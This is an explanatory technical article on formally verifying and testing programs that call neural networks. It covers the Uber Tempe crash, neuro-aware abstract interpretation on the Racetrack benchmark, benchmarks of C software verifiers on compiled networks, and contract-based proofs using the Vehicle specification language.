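# Verifying programs that call neural networks: proof, falsification and simulation toolkits

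## What has to be verified when a program calls a neural network

Many programs call a neural network and act on the number or label it returns. A driving program calls one to locate obstacles and then brakes or steers, and a bank's software calls one to screen credit applications. Verifying such a program means determining whether the code and the network together meet a stated requirement, for example, that the car never hits an obstacle. Existing methods for checking ordinary code alone or networks alone do not carry over directly to the combination. Researchers use mathematical proof where it is feasible, and elsewhere use automated search and statistical estimation in a simulator.

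### The network, the program and the loop

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a sequence of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The usual function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the outputs fit a set of examples or, in reinforcement learning, lead to a high reward.

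A trained network is a fully explicit function, but a reader could not tell from a printout of it what it does on an input that nobody has tried. Checking every case is also impractical, because each ReLU splits the computation into two cases, so a network with 100 ReLUs can have up to 2^100 combinations.

As a simple example, a braking program passes a camera image to a network ten times a second, and the network estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead. If the estimate is below 30 metres, the program applies the brakes and keeps them on until the car stops. The car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop.

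In control engineering, the plant is the physical thing under control, here the car, or the equations that model it. The program, network and plant form a closed loop. The network's estimate determines whether the car brakes, the braking determines where the car is a tenth of a second later, and the car's position determines the next image. The network's inputs therefore depend partly on its earlier outputs, which is not true of a fixed set of test images.

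"The car never hits the obstacle" is a system-level property, a requirement on the behaviour of the whole system and not on the network's output alone. It can be stated without referring to pixels or weights. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) recommends stating requirements at this level because a minimum distance from other objects is easy to write down as mathematics, whereas nobody has a formula for what makes an image an image of a pedestrian. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019), which presents a simulation toolkit of the same name, likewise judges a perception component by how its errors affect the whole closed loop.

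### Why checking one part is not enough

If an analyst examines only the braking code, they must assume that the network may return anything, because nothing in the code limits its output. However careful the analysis, it cannot rule out a run in which the network returns 200 metres every time, the program never brakes and the car hits the obstacle.

In *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*, Christakis, Eniser and colleagues tested this on Racetrack, a benchmark in which a network chooses a vehicle's acceleration on a grid map and about 400 lines of C code move the vehicle. With the network's output left unrestricted, their program analyser could not prove crash avoidance from any starting cell on any of three maps, even at its most precise settings. An analysis that passes information back and forth between the code and the network, described in the next section,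 proved it for the large majority of starting cells when the network was well trained and the added noise was mild.

Analysing only the network fails for different reasons. The analyst wants to show that the estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than some margin. A pixel array does not include the true distance, so this claim has no meaning without a model of how scenes produce images. Without that model or the program, the analyst must also consider every possible pixel array, including static that no camera on this car would record.

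Researchers who verify a network in isolation usually prove local robustness, meaning that the network's output does not change under small changes to one given input. They describe the set of all images that differ from one image by at most a small amount in each pixel, and show that the network gives the same answer across the set. This is useful if an attacker might tamper with pixels, but it guarantees little about braking, since a network that returned 100 metres for every image would be robust and the car would never brake.

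The accuracy the network needs depends on the code and the car. The car travels 2 metres between images. If the network never overestimates the distance by more than *e* metres, the program is certain to brake at the first image taken after the true distance falls below 30 − *e*. At that image the car is still at least 28 − *e* metres away. It must be more than 25 metres away to stop in time, so *e* must be less than 3. At an approach speed of 30 metres per second, the fault is in the code and no network accuracy is sufficient, because stopping takes 56 metres and the program starts to brake at less than 30 even with a perfect network.

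The timing of the network's errors matters as well as its accuracy, and an error rate measured over a set of test images does not capture timing. Suppose the camera takes images at true distances of 30, 28, 26 and 24 metres, and the network is exact except for an occasional gross overestimate. One such error at 28 metres delays braking until 26, and the car stops a metre short of the obstacle. A second error at 26 delays braking until 24, and the car hits the obstacle at 4 metres per second. Two such errors around 80 metres have no effect, because the program would not have braked there anyway.

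In Racetrack and in most real controllers, the program's values and the network's outputs depend on each other. Christakis and colleagues give the example of a driving program that passes the car's speed and direction to a network and uses the output to set the acceleration. Bounding the speed requires knowing which accelerations the network can return, and those depend on its possible inputs, which include the speed.

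A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had this structure. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed it from the vehicle's records. About 5.6 seconds before impact, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The perception software then changed its label for her repeatedly, between vehicle, bicycle and "other". At each change, the code that predicted her path discarded her past positions. For most of the approach, it therefore predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane, clear of the car. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. The code then withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it feared false alarms, and the car struck her at 39 mph.

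The driving system had reported no sensor or system failure on that trip. The operator who should have taken over was looking down, and the NTSB also faulted Uber's safety culture. But unstable labels would probably have done less harm in a program that kept the tracking history, and Uber later changed the software to keep it. Whether or not a component is a neural network, the danger from its unstable output can depend on the program that uses it.

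### Soundness, over-approximation and counterexamples

In the standard setup that Seshia and colleagues start from, a formal verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property. It either confirms that the property holds or returns a counterexample, a concrete run that violates the property. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) fits learned components into this setup by placing the network inside the system model, next to the code that calls it.

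An analysis is sound if it never declares a system safe when the system is unsafe in the model analysed. Soundness doesn't protect against errors in the model. If the model assumes a car can brake at 8 metres per second squared and a wet road allows only 5, the car needs 40 metres to stop instead of 25. The proof is still correct for the model, but it doesn't show that the real car is safe on that road.

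Proof tools usually obtain soundness through over-approximation. They cannot run a network on every image, so they compute a set that is simple to describe and contains every output the network can produce, and possibly some it cannot. If everything in this set is harmless, so is every output the network can produce. The drawback is false alarms. Suppose the network in the braking example never overestimates by more than 2 metres, but the tightest bound the tool can establish is 5. The argument above requires less than 3, so the proof fails although the car is safe. A failed proof of this kind does not show that the system is unsafe; that takes a counterexample. The code-only analysis of Racetrack used the coarsest over-approximation, in which the network may return anything, so it was sound but proved nothing.

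Most of the requirements in this field are safety properties, which state that some bad event never happens. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) contrasts them with liveness properties, which state that some good event eventually happens. One recorded run can refute a safety property, but no finite run can refute "the car eventually arrives", because the car might still arrive later. Adding a deadline removes this difficulty. For example, Christakis and colleagues require the vehicle to reach its goal within 50 steps.

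### Three kinds of result

In Corso and colleagues' notation, *x* is everything the environment can vary during a run, such as the obstacle's position, the lighting and the sensor noise. The resulting run is *f*(*x*), and ψ is the set of runs that satisfy the requirement. Analyzing a system-level property can produce a proof, a counterexample or an estimated failure rate.

A proof establishes that *f*(*x*) lies in ψ for every *x* in the model, so no run of the modelled system in the modelled environment breaks the requirement. Proof is a white-box method, meaning that the analyst has to reason about the inside of the system. Proofs scale badly because they have to cover every possible execution. They suit systems with few numerical inputs, a small network and known dynamics. Racetrack is a good example, since its network has 14 inputs and 9 outputs, and simple rules on a grid govern the motion.

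A counterexample is a single *x* for which *f*(*x*) falls outside ψ. It shows that the system, as simulated, can fail in this particular way. Falsification is the automated search for such an *x*. It can treat the system as a black box, running it in different situations and observing the results, so the size of the network hardly matters. Corso and colleagues note that analysts can formally verify some small networks from their weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this and need black-box treatment. Projects that involve camera images or other road users therefore tend towards falsification. However, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsifiers tend to converge on one failure, typically the most likely or the most severe, and leave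 the other ways of failing unexplored.

An estimated failure rate adds a probability model *p*(*x*) of how often each situation arises. It approximates P_fail, the probability that *f*(*x*) falls outside ψ when *x* follows that model. The estimate shows, within a margin of error, how often the system would fail if situations occurred with the frequencies in the model. Certifying authorities tend to want this figure. Like falsification, the method works for systems too large to prove anything about, but it requires more, because somebody has to justify *p*(*x*) from data or expert knowledge, and because failures of a mature system can be so rare that plain random simulation almost never produces one.

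A search that finds no failure is none of these. Corso and colleagues say only that confidence grows with further sampling. A later section covers the statistical question of how much confidence a given number of runs without a failure justifies.

*Algorithms for Validation*, the textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, similarly separates falsification and failure-probability estimation from formal methods for reachability, which compute all the states a system can reach. Small design decisions can change which group of methods suits a system. If the braking program read the obstacle's range and closing speed from a radar, and a small network turned those two numbers into a braking command, it would be reasonable to attempt a proof. If the program used a camera and a large image network instead, the realistic aims would be to find counterexamples and estimate failure rates.

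### Open environments

Each of these results depends on a model of the environment, and for many systems that model is the weakest part. An open environment is one whose objects, agents and conditions nobody can list beforehand. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) contrasts traditional software, whose correctness is defined relative to a fixed and known machine model, with robots and similar systems, which work in surroundings that are "at best partially known by the system designer". Dreossi and colleagues note that in city traffic even the number of agents is uncertain, let alone their intentions. They add that engineers often use machine learning because the surroundings are too complicated for hand-written rules, so the systems that most need a good environment model are often the ones for which it is hardest to write.

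Analysts usually handle an unknown environment by over-approximating it, letting the other agents do anything physically possible. This works for a device driver or a memory protocol, whose interface to the outside is well defined. In traffic, according to Seshia and colleagues, it produces too many spurious bug reports to be useful. For example, a pedestrian who may do anything can step out 10 metres in front of a car that needs 25 metres to stop, and no braking program can prevent that collision. The analyst therefore has to exclude some behaviour, and the result holds only where that behaviour does not occur.

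Designers can narrow the environment by restricting where and when the system runs, as Uber did in Tempe. According to the NTSB, the software would engage only on routes Uber had mapped in advance, and the company limited testing to speeds of up to 45 mph and excluded highways, heavy rain and snow. Those limits narrowed the range of roads and weather the system would face, but they did not restrict who might cross the road. The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and it assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The woman with the bicycle was crossing about 380 feet from the nearest one.

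## Proving a property of the code and the network together

If the environment is simple enough to describe completely, as Racetrack is, an analyst can try to prove a property for every run of the program and network together. Christakis and colleagues applied a method to Racetrack that builds on abstract interpretation, which runs a program on descriptions of sets of values, such as "between 0 and 1", instead of single values. One abstract run covers every ordinary run whose values fit the descriptions.

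### Abstract interpretation

An abstract domain is the collection of descriptions that an analysis can use. In the interval domain, the simplest common choice, the analyser keeps a lower and an upper bound for each variable. Each description *d* stands for a set of ordinary values, written γ(*d*). For example, γ([0, 1]) is the set of all numbers from 0 to 1. A domain also has a top element, ⊤, which stands for every possible value and is used when the analyser has no information.

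A transfer function computes the effect of a program statement on a description. If *y* lies in [*a*, *b*] and *z* lies in [*c*, *d*], the statement x := y + z puts *x* in [*a* + *c*, *b* + *d*]. ReLU turns [*a*, *b*] into [max(0, *a*), max(0, *b*)]. For the analysis to be sound, each transfer function must return a description that includes every value the statement could produce. A network consists of weighted sums and simple functions such as ReLU, so an analyser can carry intervals through it layer by layer. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) defines a similar interval analysis for networks that stays sound under floating-point rounding.

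When two paths through a program meet again, such as after an if-statement, the analyser takes the join (⊔) of their two descriptions, which covers everything that either one covers. In the interval domain, the join can add values that neither path produces. For example, the join of [0, 1] and [4, 5] is [0, 5], which includes 3.

A program may go round a loop any number of times, so the analyser looks for a fixpoint, a description *X* of the state at the top of the loop that does not grow when the loop body runs once more. If *S*₀ describes the state on entry, *F* is the effect of one pass and ⊑ means "is covered by", then *X* must satisfy *S*₀ ⊑ *X* and *F*(*X*) ⊑ *X*. Such an *X* covers the state after any number of passes. The analyser finds it by starting from *S*₀ and repeatedly replacing *X* with *X* ⊔ *F*(*X*) until nothing changes. If a bound keeps growing, the analyser can apply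 widening, which typically replaces that bound with infinity. Widening guarantees that the analysis stops, but the resulting bound is often too loose to prove the property.

### A loop with a one-unit network

A very small program shows how much the choice of domain matters. Its network has one unit, which computes ReLU(1 − *s*) from a speed *s*, and the program adds the result to the speed:

```
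s := any number from 0 to 1
repeat any number of times:
    o := ReLU(1 - s)
    s := s + o
```

In an ordinary run, the first pass sets *s* to *s* + (1 − *s*) = 1. From then on the network returns 0 and *s* stays at 1. The speed therefore never exceeds 1, and the task is to prove it.

If the analyser ignores the network and lets *o* take any value, then *s* can take any value after one pass, so the analyser cannot prove any bound.

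With plain intervals, the analyser does use the network but still fails:

| Pass | *s* before the pass | *o* | *s* after the pass | Join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| 2 | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 3] | [0, 3] |
| 3 | [0, 3] | [0, 1] | [0, 4] | [0, 4] |

The upper bound grows by 1 on every pass, and widening sends it to infinity. The bounds on *o* are correct and tight in every row, but the addition is imprecise because the intervals do not record that the network returns 1 only when *s* is 0. The analyser therefore also adds an output of 1 to a speed of 1, then to a speed of 2, and so on.

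The interval stops growing if the analyser splits it at *s* = 1, where the ReLU switches from passing on its input to returning zero. After the first pass, *s* lies in [0, 2], as before. On the second pass, the analyser treats [0, 1] and [1, 2] separately. From [0, 1], *s* again ends in [0, 2]. From [1, 2], 1 − *s* is never positive, so the network returns exactly 0 and *s* stays in [1, 2]. Both results lie inside [0, 2], so [0, 2] is a fixpoint and the analyser has proved *s* ≤ 2.

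Finer splitting gives a tighter bound. If the analyser cuts [0, 1] into *n* equal pieces, the same calculation proves *s* ≤ 1 + 1/*n*, which is 1.1 for ten pieces. No finite number of pieces gives exactly 1, and the computation needed rises steeply with the number of inputs. Cutting each of Racetrack's 14 network inputs into ten pieces would produce 10¹⁴ combinations.

An analyser that records relations between variables needs no splitting. For *s* in [0, 1], the input to the ReLU is never negative, so the output satisfies *o* = 1 − *s*. Substituting this into the addition gives *s* + *o* = 1. The join with the starting interval is [0, 1], which is already a fixpoint, so *s* ≤ 1. This proof works only if the analysis of the network passes the relation between *s* and *o* to the analysis of the program.

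### Neuro-aware program analysis

Christakis and colleagues named their method neuro-aware program analysis. A program analyser works through the code as usual and hands over to a separate network analyser whenever it reaches a network call. Suppose the call is o := nn(i₁, …, iₙ) and *d* is the program analyser's description of the state just before it. The combined analysis then takes five steps:

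1. It projects *d* onto the inputs i₁, …, iₙ, which discards everything about the other variables.
2. It converts the projected description into the format of the network analyser.
3. It runs the network analyser on this set of inputs and obtains a description of the possible outputs.
4. It converts that description back into the program analyser's format.
5. It drops the old value of *o* from *d* and conjoins what remains with the new information.

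As a formula, the state after the call is

forget(*d*, *o*) ⊓ convert⁻¹(*N*(convert(project(*d*, i₁, …, iₙ)))),

where *N* is the network analysis and ⊓, the meet, keeps the states that fit both descriptions. In the speed example, suppose the program also counts its passes and *d* is "*s* in [0, 1], count = 0". The projection keeps only *s*, the network analyser returns [0, 1], and the conjunction is "*s* in [0, 1], count = 0, *o* in [0, 1]". The final step is necessary because the count never went to the network analyser. The program analyser can keep that part of *d* because a network call changes nothing except *o*.

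On the next pass, the program's new state determines a new set of network inputs, so the two analysers keep exchanging information until the analysis of the loop reaches a fixpoint. The two conversions may lose precision, but converting a description and then converting it back must give a description that still includes every original value. Under that condition, the combination is sound whenever both analysers are. The network analyser doesn't have to use abstract interpretation. It can use any sound method that takes a set of inputs and returns a set that includes all the corresponding outputs.

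The implementation combines existing tools. The program analyser, Crab, works on LLVM bitcode, an intermediate form that the Clang compiler produces from C. To analyse the network, Christakis and colleagues used either DeepSymbol or ERAN, originally built to check local robustness. Neuro-aware analysis starts the network analyser from the set of states the program can be in when it calls the network, instead of from small changes to one image.

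Both network analysers track relations inside the network. For example, if two units both hold the value *x*, with *x* in [0, 1], and the next unit subtracts one from the other, intervals alone give [−1, 1], although the answer is always 0. DeepSymbol avoids this by carrying linear equations between units along with its intervals. ERAN, in the configuration used here, carries linear inequalities in a domain called DeepPoly. But in the Racetrack implementation, the network analyser returns only an interval for each output, so a relation such as *o* = 1 − *s* would be lost, and the program analyser would again have to use intervals or splitting.

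### Losing precision at the boundary

Converting a precise network analyser's result back to the program's domain can lose that precision. Christakis and colleagues give the example of a network that chooses a vehicle's next move, coded as a number from 0 to 7. Suppose the network analyser establishes that only moves 1 and 7 are possible. The interval domain cannot represent "1 or 7", so the conversion produces [1, 7], which also admits moves 2 to 6. Because the codes are only labels, these extra moves need not be intermediate between moves 1 and 7, and any of them could send the vehicle into a wall.

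In Racetrack, this loss made the proofs fail. The researchers therefore ran Crab with the Boxes domain, which describes values using Boolean combinations of intervals. Boxes can express "1 or 7" directly and can keep the two halves of the split speed interval apart. It does not record linear relations, but this mattered less in Racetrack than it would in the speed example, because the program turns the network's output into one of a few discrete accelerations.

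Boxes alone was still not enough, because the program stores its map in an array and checks cells to see whether the vehicle has crashed. Suppose the vehicle is either at column 3 of row 7 or at column 4 of row 8, on a map 12 cells wide. Clang flattens the two-dimensional array, so row 7, column 3 becomes entry 12 × 7 + 3 = 87 and row 8, column 4 becomes entry 100. An analyser that tracks only the range of the entry number, [87, 100], has to consider 14 cells, including those at the right edge of row 7 and the left edge of row 8. If any of them contains an obstacle, the analyser reports a possible crash.

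Christakis and colleagues solved this by treating an array read in the same way as a network call. The program fills its map arrays at the start and never changes them, so a separate analysis can look up their actual contents. It lists the concrete index combinations that the current description of the program state allows, reads each entry, and converts the resulting set of values back into such a description. Their example is the array {0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13} with an index between 0 and 6. An analyser that summarises the whole array with one interval gets [0, 13] and cannot prove that the entry is below 13. Looking up the seven permitted entries gives {0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8}, which is enough to prove the bound even after conversion to the interval [0, 8]. The same method would work for other code with fixed lookup tables, such as fast hash functions, but not for an array that the program keeps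 updating.

### The Racetrack experiments

The Racetrack network has four layers, with 64 ReLU units in each hidden layer. The program calls it on every move, for up to 50 moves. The network receives the vehicle's position, velocity and distances to goals and obstacles, and computes a confidence value for each possible acceleration. The program normally applies the acceleration with the highest value.

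The researchers analysed 26 variants, which differed in the map, the quality of the network, the noise and the surrounding code. They ran a separate analysis for each possible starting cell. An analysis could prove that the vehicle always reaches the goal, prove only that it never crashes, or fail to prove either, possibly only because of over-approximation.

Two kinds of noise made the task harder. Under environment noise, the program may at any move ignore the network and apply zero acceleration, which imitates slippery ground. This noise is off near obstacles, which in the mildest setting means within three cells. Under network noise, the vehicle may take any acceleration whose confidence could exceed 0.25. The counts below are for well-trained networks, and the times are averages per start cell under the mildest environment noise.

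| Map | Network analyser | Goal proved, environment noise | Time per cell | Goal proved, network noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (12 × 35) | DeepSymbol | 216 | 15 min | 170 |
| Small (12 × 35) | ERAN | 214 | 8 min | 181 |
| Big (30 × 33) | DeepSymbol | 455 | 19 min | 109 |
| Big (30 × 33) | ERAN | 459 | 17 min | 131 |
| Ring (45 × 50) | DeepSymbol | 499 | 12 min | 195 |
| Ring (45 × 50) | ERAN | 485 | 18 min | 203 |

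The small map has 233 possible start cells, so 216 is about 93% of them. Crab alone proved none, so the difference comes entirely from passing information between the two analysers.

The percentage makes the result look somewhat more impressive than it is, because the mildest environment noise leaves parts of the track with no noise. The top twelve rows of the small map form a corridor four to six cells wide between obstacles. Every cell there is within three cells of an obstacle, which is too close for this noise to act, so the vehicle's path through the corridor from a given start is fully determined. When Christakis and colleagues let the noise act closer to obstacles, they could prove fewer start cells safe. They did not try noise right up to the obstacles, because they expected to be unable to prove any start cell safe.

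Network noise has no such quiet zones, and on the big map the number of proved cells falls from 455 to 109 with DeepSymbol. Some of this drop may come from real crashes, since a vehicle that can take its second or third choice of acceleration is harder to keep on the track. Imprecision in the analysis probably contributes too. The confidence values sum to 1, so at most three accelerations can exceed 0.25 in any single state. But the analysis applies the threshold to its upper bound for each confidence value over all the states the vehicle might be in, and loose bounds add further accelerations. Imprecision would also explain why ERAN does slightly better than DeepSymbol on all three maps under network noise, although neither is consistently better under environment noise.

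The comparison also depends on the property. On the ring map with environment noise, Crab proved crash avoidance for more cells with ERAN (556) than with DeepSymbol (505), but goal reachability for fewer. The crash avoidance totals include 71 cells with ERAN and 6 with DeepSymbol for which Crab did not prove goal reachability.

The analysis produced fewer proofs for poorly trained networks. Christakis and colleagues measured a network's quality by its average reward over 100 runs. A good network collected more than 70% of the maximum, a moderate one about 50% and a poor one about 30%. The one exception to the trend was on the big map, where the analysis proved crash avoidance more often for the poor network than for the moderate one. They suspect this is because training penalised crashes more heavily than getting stuck, so a network early in training may learn mainly to avoid crashing.

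They also changed the program to compensate for a mediocre network. Before each move, the code simulates one or three further steps using the network's predicted accelerations, and it reverses the acceleration if the simulation predicts a crash. With a moderately trained network on the small map, the analysis proved some cells safe that it could not prove safe without lookahead. Analyzing the network alone could not have revealed this improvement, because the network did not change. But the extra network calls raised the average time per cell from 28 minutes to 72 with one step of lookahead and 107 with three. A few cells provable with one step were no longer provable with three, because the analysis was less precise on the more complex program.

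### How far the result extends

The Racetrack program uses only whole numbers, because Crab and most similar tools have difficulty with floating-point variables. A thin layer of code converts the whole numbers into scaled decimals for the network analysis and maps the network's outputs back to discrete actions. A real car's controller computes with continuous speeds and distances, and the car's motion follows differential equations, which require the methods described in a later section. Each Racetrack map had its own network, and these networks were tiny compared with one that processes camera images.

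With DeepSymbol, the network analysis took 16% to 30% of the running time on the three maps under the mildest environment noise, and Crab took most of the rest. A faster network analyser would therefore help only a little in those cases, and a longer program could be as much of an obstacle as a larger network.

Starting from one cell at a time also keeps the problem small, because the initial description is a single state that spreads out only through noise. Proving safety for a whole region of starting states at once would be closer to what a designer needs, but much harder for the domain to handle. Proofs for some cells also do not automatically establish safety for others. On the published maps, a cell without a proof can be surrounded by cells that have one. Christakis and colleagues explain that the vehicle may never enter that cell from its neighbours, or may enter it only at a safe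 speed and in a safe direction.

Racetrack may not have needed abstract interpretation. Christakis and colleagues argue that noise makes it intractable to enumerate every execution path, since the number of paths grows exponentially over 50 moves, but many of those paths lead to the same state. A vehicle that stays on the small map cannot have moved more than 11 cells sideways or 34 lengthwise in its last move, which leaves fewer than 700,000 combinations of position and velocity. A search that remembers the states it has visited could probably check them all, and would return a concrete crash wherever one exists. The experiment is good evidence that the two analysers can work together precisely. However, the case for preferring the method to exhaustive search depends on programs with far more states than Racetrack, and the experiments do not include any.

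### Compiling the network to C

Another way to analyse code and network together is to turn the network into code. Tools such as onnx2c and keras2c translate a trained network into plain C, and an ordinary software verifier can then check the whole program. Because a single verifier analyses everything, a relation like *o* = 1 − *s* can't be lost in a conversion between two analysers. The proof also applies to the arithmetic the computer actually performs, whereas most specialised network verifiers assume exact real numbers.

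Verifiers have so far performed poorly on the resulting code. *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) assembled 32 networks and 607 properties in C, and leading verifiers struggled with them. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, tested eight verifiers on a larger collection of 912 programs, 450 safe and 462 unsafe. The programs range from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program.

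| Verifier | Correct verdicts | Unsafe program declared safe | Safe program declared unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

On average, a verifier gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%. On the rest, it ran out of time or memory, stopped with an error or returned no verdict. Most wrong verdicts were false alarms, which waste an engineer's time. PeSCo's ten errors are more serious because it reported unsafe programs as safe. CBMC had the most correct verdicts, but 305 of its 371 were on unsafe programs, so it was much better at finding violations than at proving their absence.

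Some of the errors occurred because the verifiers did not properly model functions from the C mathematical library. When the researchers supplied explicit C code for those functions, almost all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong verdicts on the 180 affected programs disappeared. The same change led CPAChecker and PeSCo to return more verdicts on those programs, most of them wrong.

Performance fell quickly with size. The average verifier correctly solved 42% of the tasks on a single small network layer, but fewer than 10% in every category of whole networks. The closest match to Racetrack is a set of 296 tasks on networks trained by reinforcement learning, with four to eight inputs and two hidden layers of 64 to 256 units. CBMC solved 80 of these, and the other seven verifiers solved none. Each task calls the network once, with no control program around it, whereas a Racetrack run can call it 50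 times. Nobody appears to have run these verifiers on Racetrack itself, but this indirect comparison suggests that compiling the network to C would not have worked there.

Progress since then has been uneven. The researchers, who help to develop ESBMC, tracked it across successive editions of SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers. The 2024 version solved 162 of the 912 programs with no wrong answers. The 2025 version solved 231 but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version made no errors but solved only 114. The competition now includes the larger benchmark, which gives other developers a reason to work on it. But the benchmark is a small part of the competition, which in 2026 covered 61 verifiers and 36,402 C tasks (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*).

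As of 2026, no widely known work directly extends neuro-aware program analysis to floating-point programs or larger networks. One reason may be that the field has given priority to efficient algorithms for verifying networks and treated programming-language support as secondary, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues observe in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). In the nearest current work, Manino and colleagues plan to build techniques from network verifiers, including linear bounds and systematic case splitting, into verifiers for ordinary code. If that succeeds, a single tool could keep track of relations between the program's variables and the network's outputs through the entire proof.

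## Proving the network's part separately and using it in the program's proof

An analyst can split the proof at the network call instead of analysing the code and the network together. The analyst writes a contract that requires the network to map every input in one set to an output in another. A network verifier proves that the trained network meets this contract. The program's proof then relies on the contract and doesn't use the network's weights, so developers who retrain the network only have to run the verifier again.

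Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, write such a program as *s*(*u* ∘ *f* ∘ *e*). Here *f* is the network, *e* converts the program's quantities into the network's input numbers, *u* converts the outputs back, and *s* is everything else. To prove a system-level property Ψ, the analyst chooses a property Φ for the network together with its conversions and a property Ξ for the network alone, and proves three statements:

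1. Any component that satisfies Φ makes the program satisfy Ψ. This concerns only ordinary code, so a person can prove it in a proof assistant, which is software that checks a human-written proof step by step.
2. Any network that satisfies Ξ also satisfies Φ once *e* and *u* surround it.
3. The trained network satisfies Ξ. This is a job for a network verifier, because proof assistants cope badly with networks. The largest network that anyone has verified entirely inside one has a few hundred units.

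### A car in a cross-wind

Daggitt and colleagues apply this to a car on a straight road 6 metres wide. A cross-wind pushes the car sideways, and a noisy sensor measures its distance from the centre line. The network receives the current and previous readings and returns a change in sideways velocity. The car must never leave the road, provided the wind speed never changes by more than 1 metre per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres.

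The contract follows from a short calculation. Let *p* and *p*′ be the car's previous and current positions, *r* and *r*′ the sensor readings, and *c* the network's output. The car moved *p*′ − *p* in the last step and would move the same distance again if neither its velocity nor the wind changed. Its next position is therefore

*p*″ = 2*p*′ − *p* + *c* + (change in wind).

Each position equals the reading minus the sensor error, so

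*p*″ = (*c* + 2*r*′ − *r*) + (change in wind) + (previous error − 2 × current error).

The wind term is at most 1 and the error term at most 0.75. The road ends 3 metres from the centre, which leaves 3 − 1 − 0.75 = 1.25 for the part the network controls. While the car is on the road, the readings are at most 3.25. The contract Φ is therefore:

if |*r*′| ≤ 3.25 and |*r*| ≤ 3.25, then |*c* + 2*r*′ − *r*| < 1.25.

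Daggitt and colleagues use this condition as a lemma in the proof assistant Agda. They prove the car's safety by induction, showing that if the car is on the road at two consecutive steps, it is on the road at the next one. The result covers drives of any length, whereas the Racetrack analysis stopped at 50 moves.

The same calculation shows the effect of a contract that is too weak or too strong. If the contract allowed a deviation of 1.5 instead of 1.25, more networks would pass, but the car could end up 3.25 metres from the centre and the program's proof would fail. If the contract required *c* = *r* − 2*r*′ exactly, the program's proof would be easy, but a trained network would almost certainly miss the exact value for some input, and the verifier would report a counterexample even though the car was in no danger. The range of workable contracts may also be narrow. If the sensor error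 could reach 0.5 metres, the permitted deviation would shrink from 1.25 to 0.5, and if the error could reach two-thirds of a metre, the permitted deviation would be zero.

A person has to find Φ, which takes knowledge of the problem, whereas joint analysis works out the network's inputs and outputs automatically. Finding Φ was easy in this example because the formula *r* − 2*r*′ could do the network's job. Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy, and a network that reads camera images has no such formula.

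### Metres and normalised numbers

The program works in metres, but networks learn best from inputs scaled to a standard range. In the car example, *e* turns a reading *r* into (*r* + 4)/8, which maps the range from −4 to 4 metres onto the range from 0 to 1. If *a* and *b* are the scaled current and previous readings, the contract becomes the network property Ξ:

if *a* and *b* lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625, then 2.75 < *c* + 16*a* − 8*b* < 5.25.

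An engineer who knows about roads could not tell from this formula whether it is the right one. Suppose a verifier has proved it for a network that returns exactly *c* = 4 − 16*a* + 8*b*, but the programmer forgot to add 4 before dividing by 8. The car is travelling parallel to the centre line, 1 metre to the right of it, in a steady wind with a perfect sensor. Both inputs should be 0.625, and the network would then return −1 and bring the car back to the centre. The code instead passes 0.125 twice, which is the scaled value for 3 metres to the left. The network returns 3, and the car moves to 4 metres right of centre, off the road. The network's proof is correct, and here the inputs were in the verified range and the output satisfied Ξ, but the proof does not show that this program keeps the car on the road.

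Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical method for connecting the two proofs. Network verifiers cannot analyze arbitrary conversion code, and in a proof assistant the user would have to write out and handle Ξ by hand, possibly for tens of thousands of inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues give another example, a yes/no input coded as 0 or 1. Verifiers usually let such an input take any value from 0 to 1, so they may return a counterexample at 0.97, which has no meaning in the program. Restricting the input to 0 and 1 represents it exactly, but every such restriction greatly increases the computation needed for verification.

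### One specification for three tools

Vehicle, a specification language with a compiler, addresses this gap. The user writes Φ and the conversions once, in the program's units, and the compiler translates them for three kinds of tool.

The car's contract produces two queries for the network verifier Marabou, each of which describes a violation. Marabou searches for permitted inputs with *c* + 16*a* − 8*b* ≥ 5.25 in the first query and *c* + 16*a* − 8*b* ≤ 2.75 in the second. If it shows that neither query has a solution, the network meets the contract. If it finds a solution, Vehicle converts this counterexample back into metres. Marabou handles only linear constraints, so if a specification multiplies two unknowns, Vehicle rejects it and explains where the problem arose.

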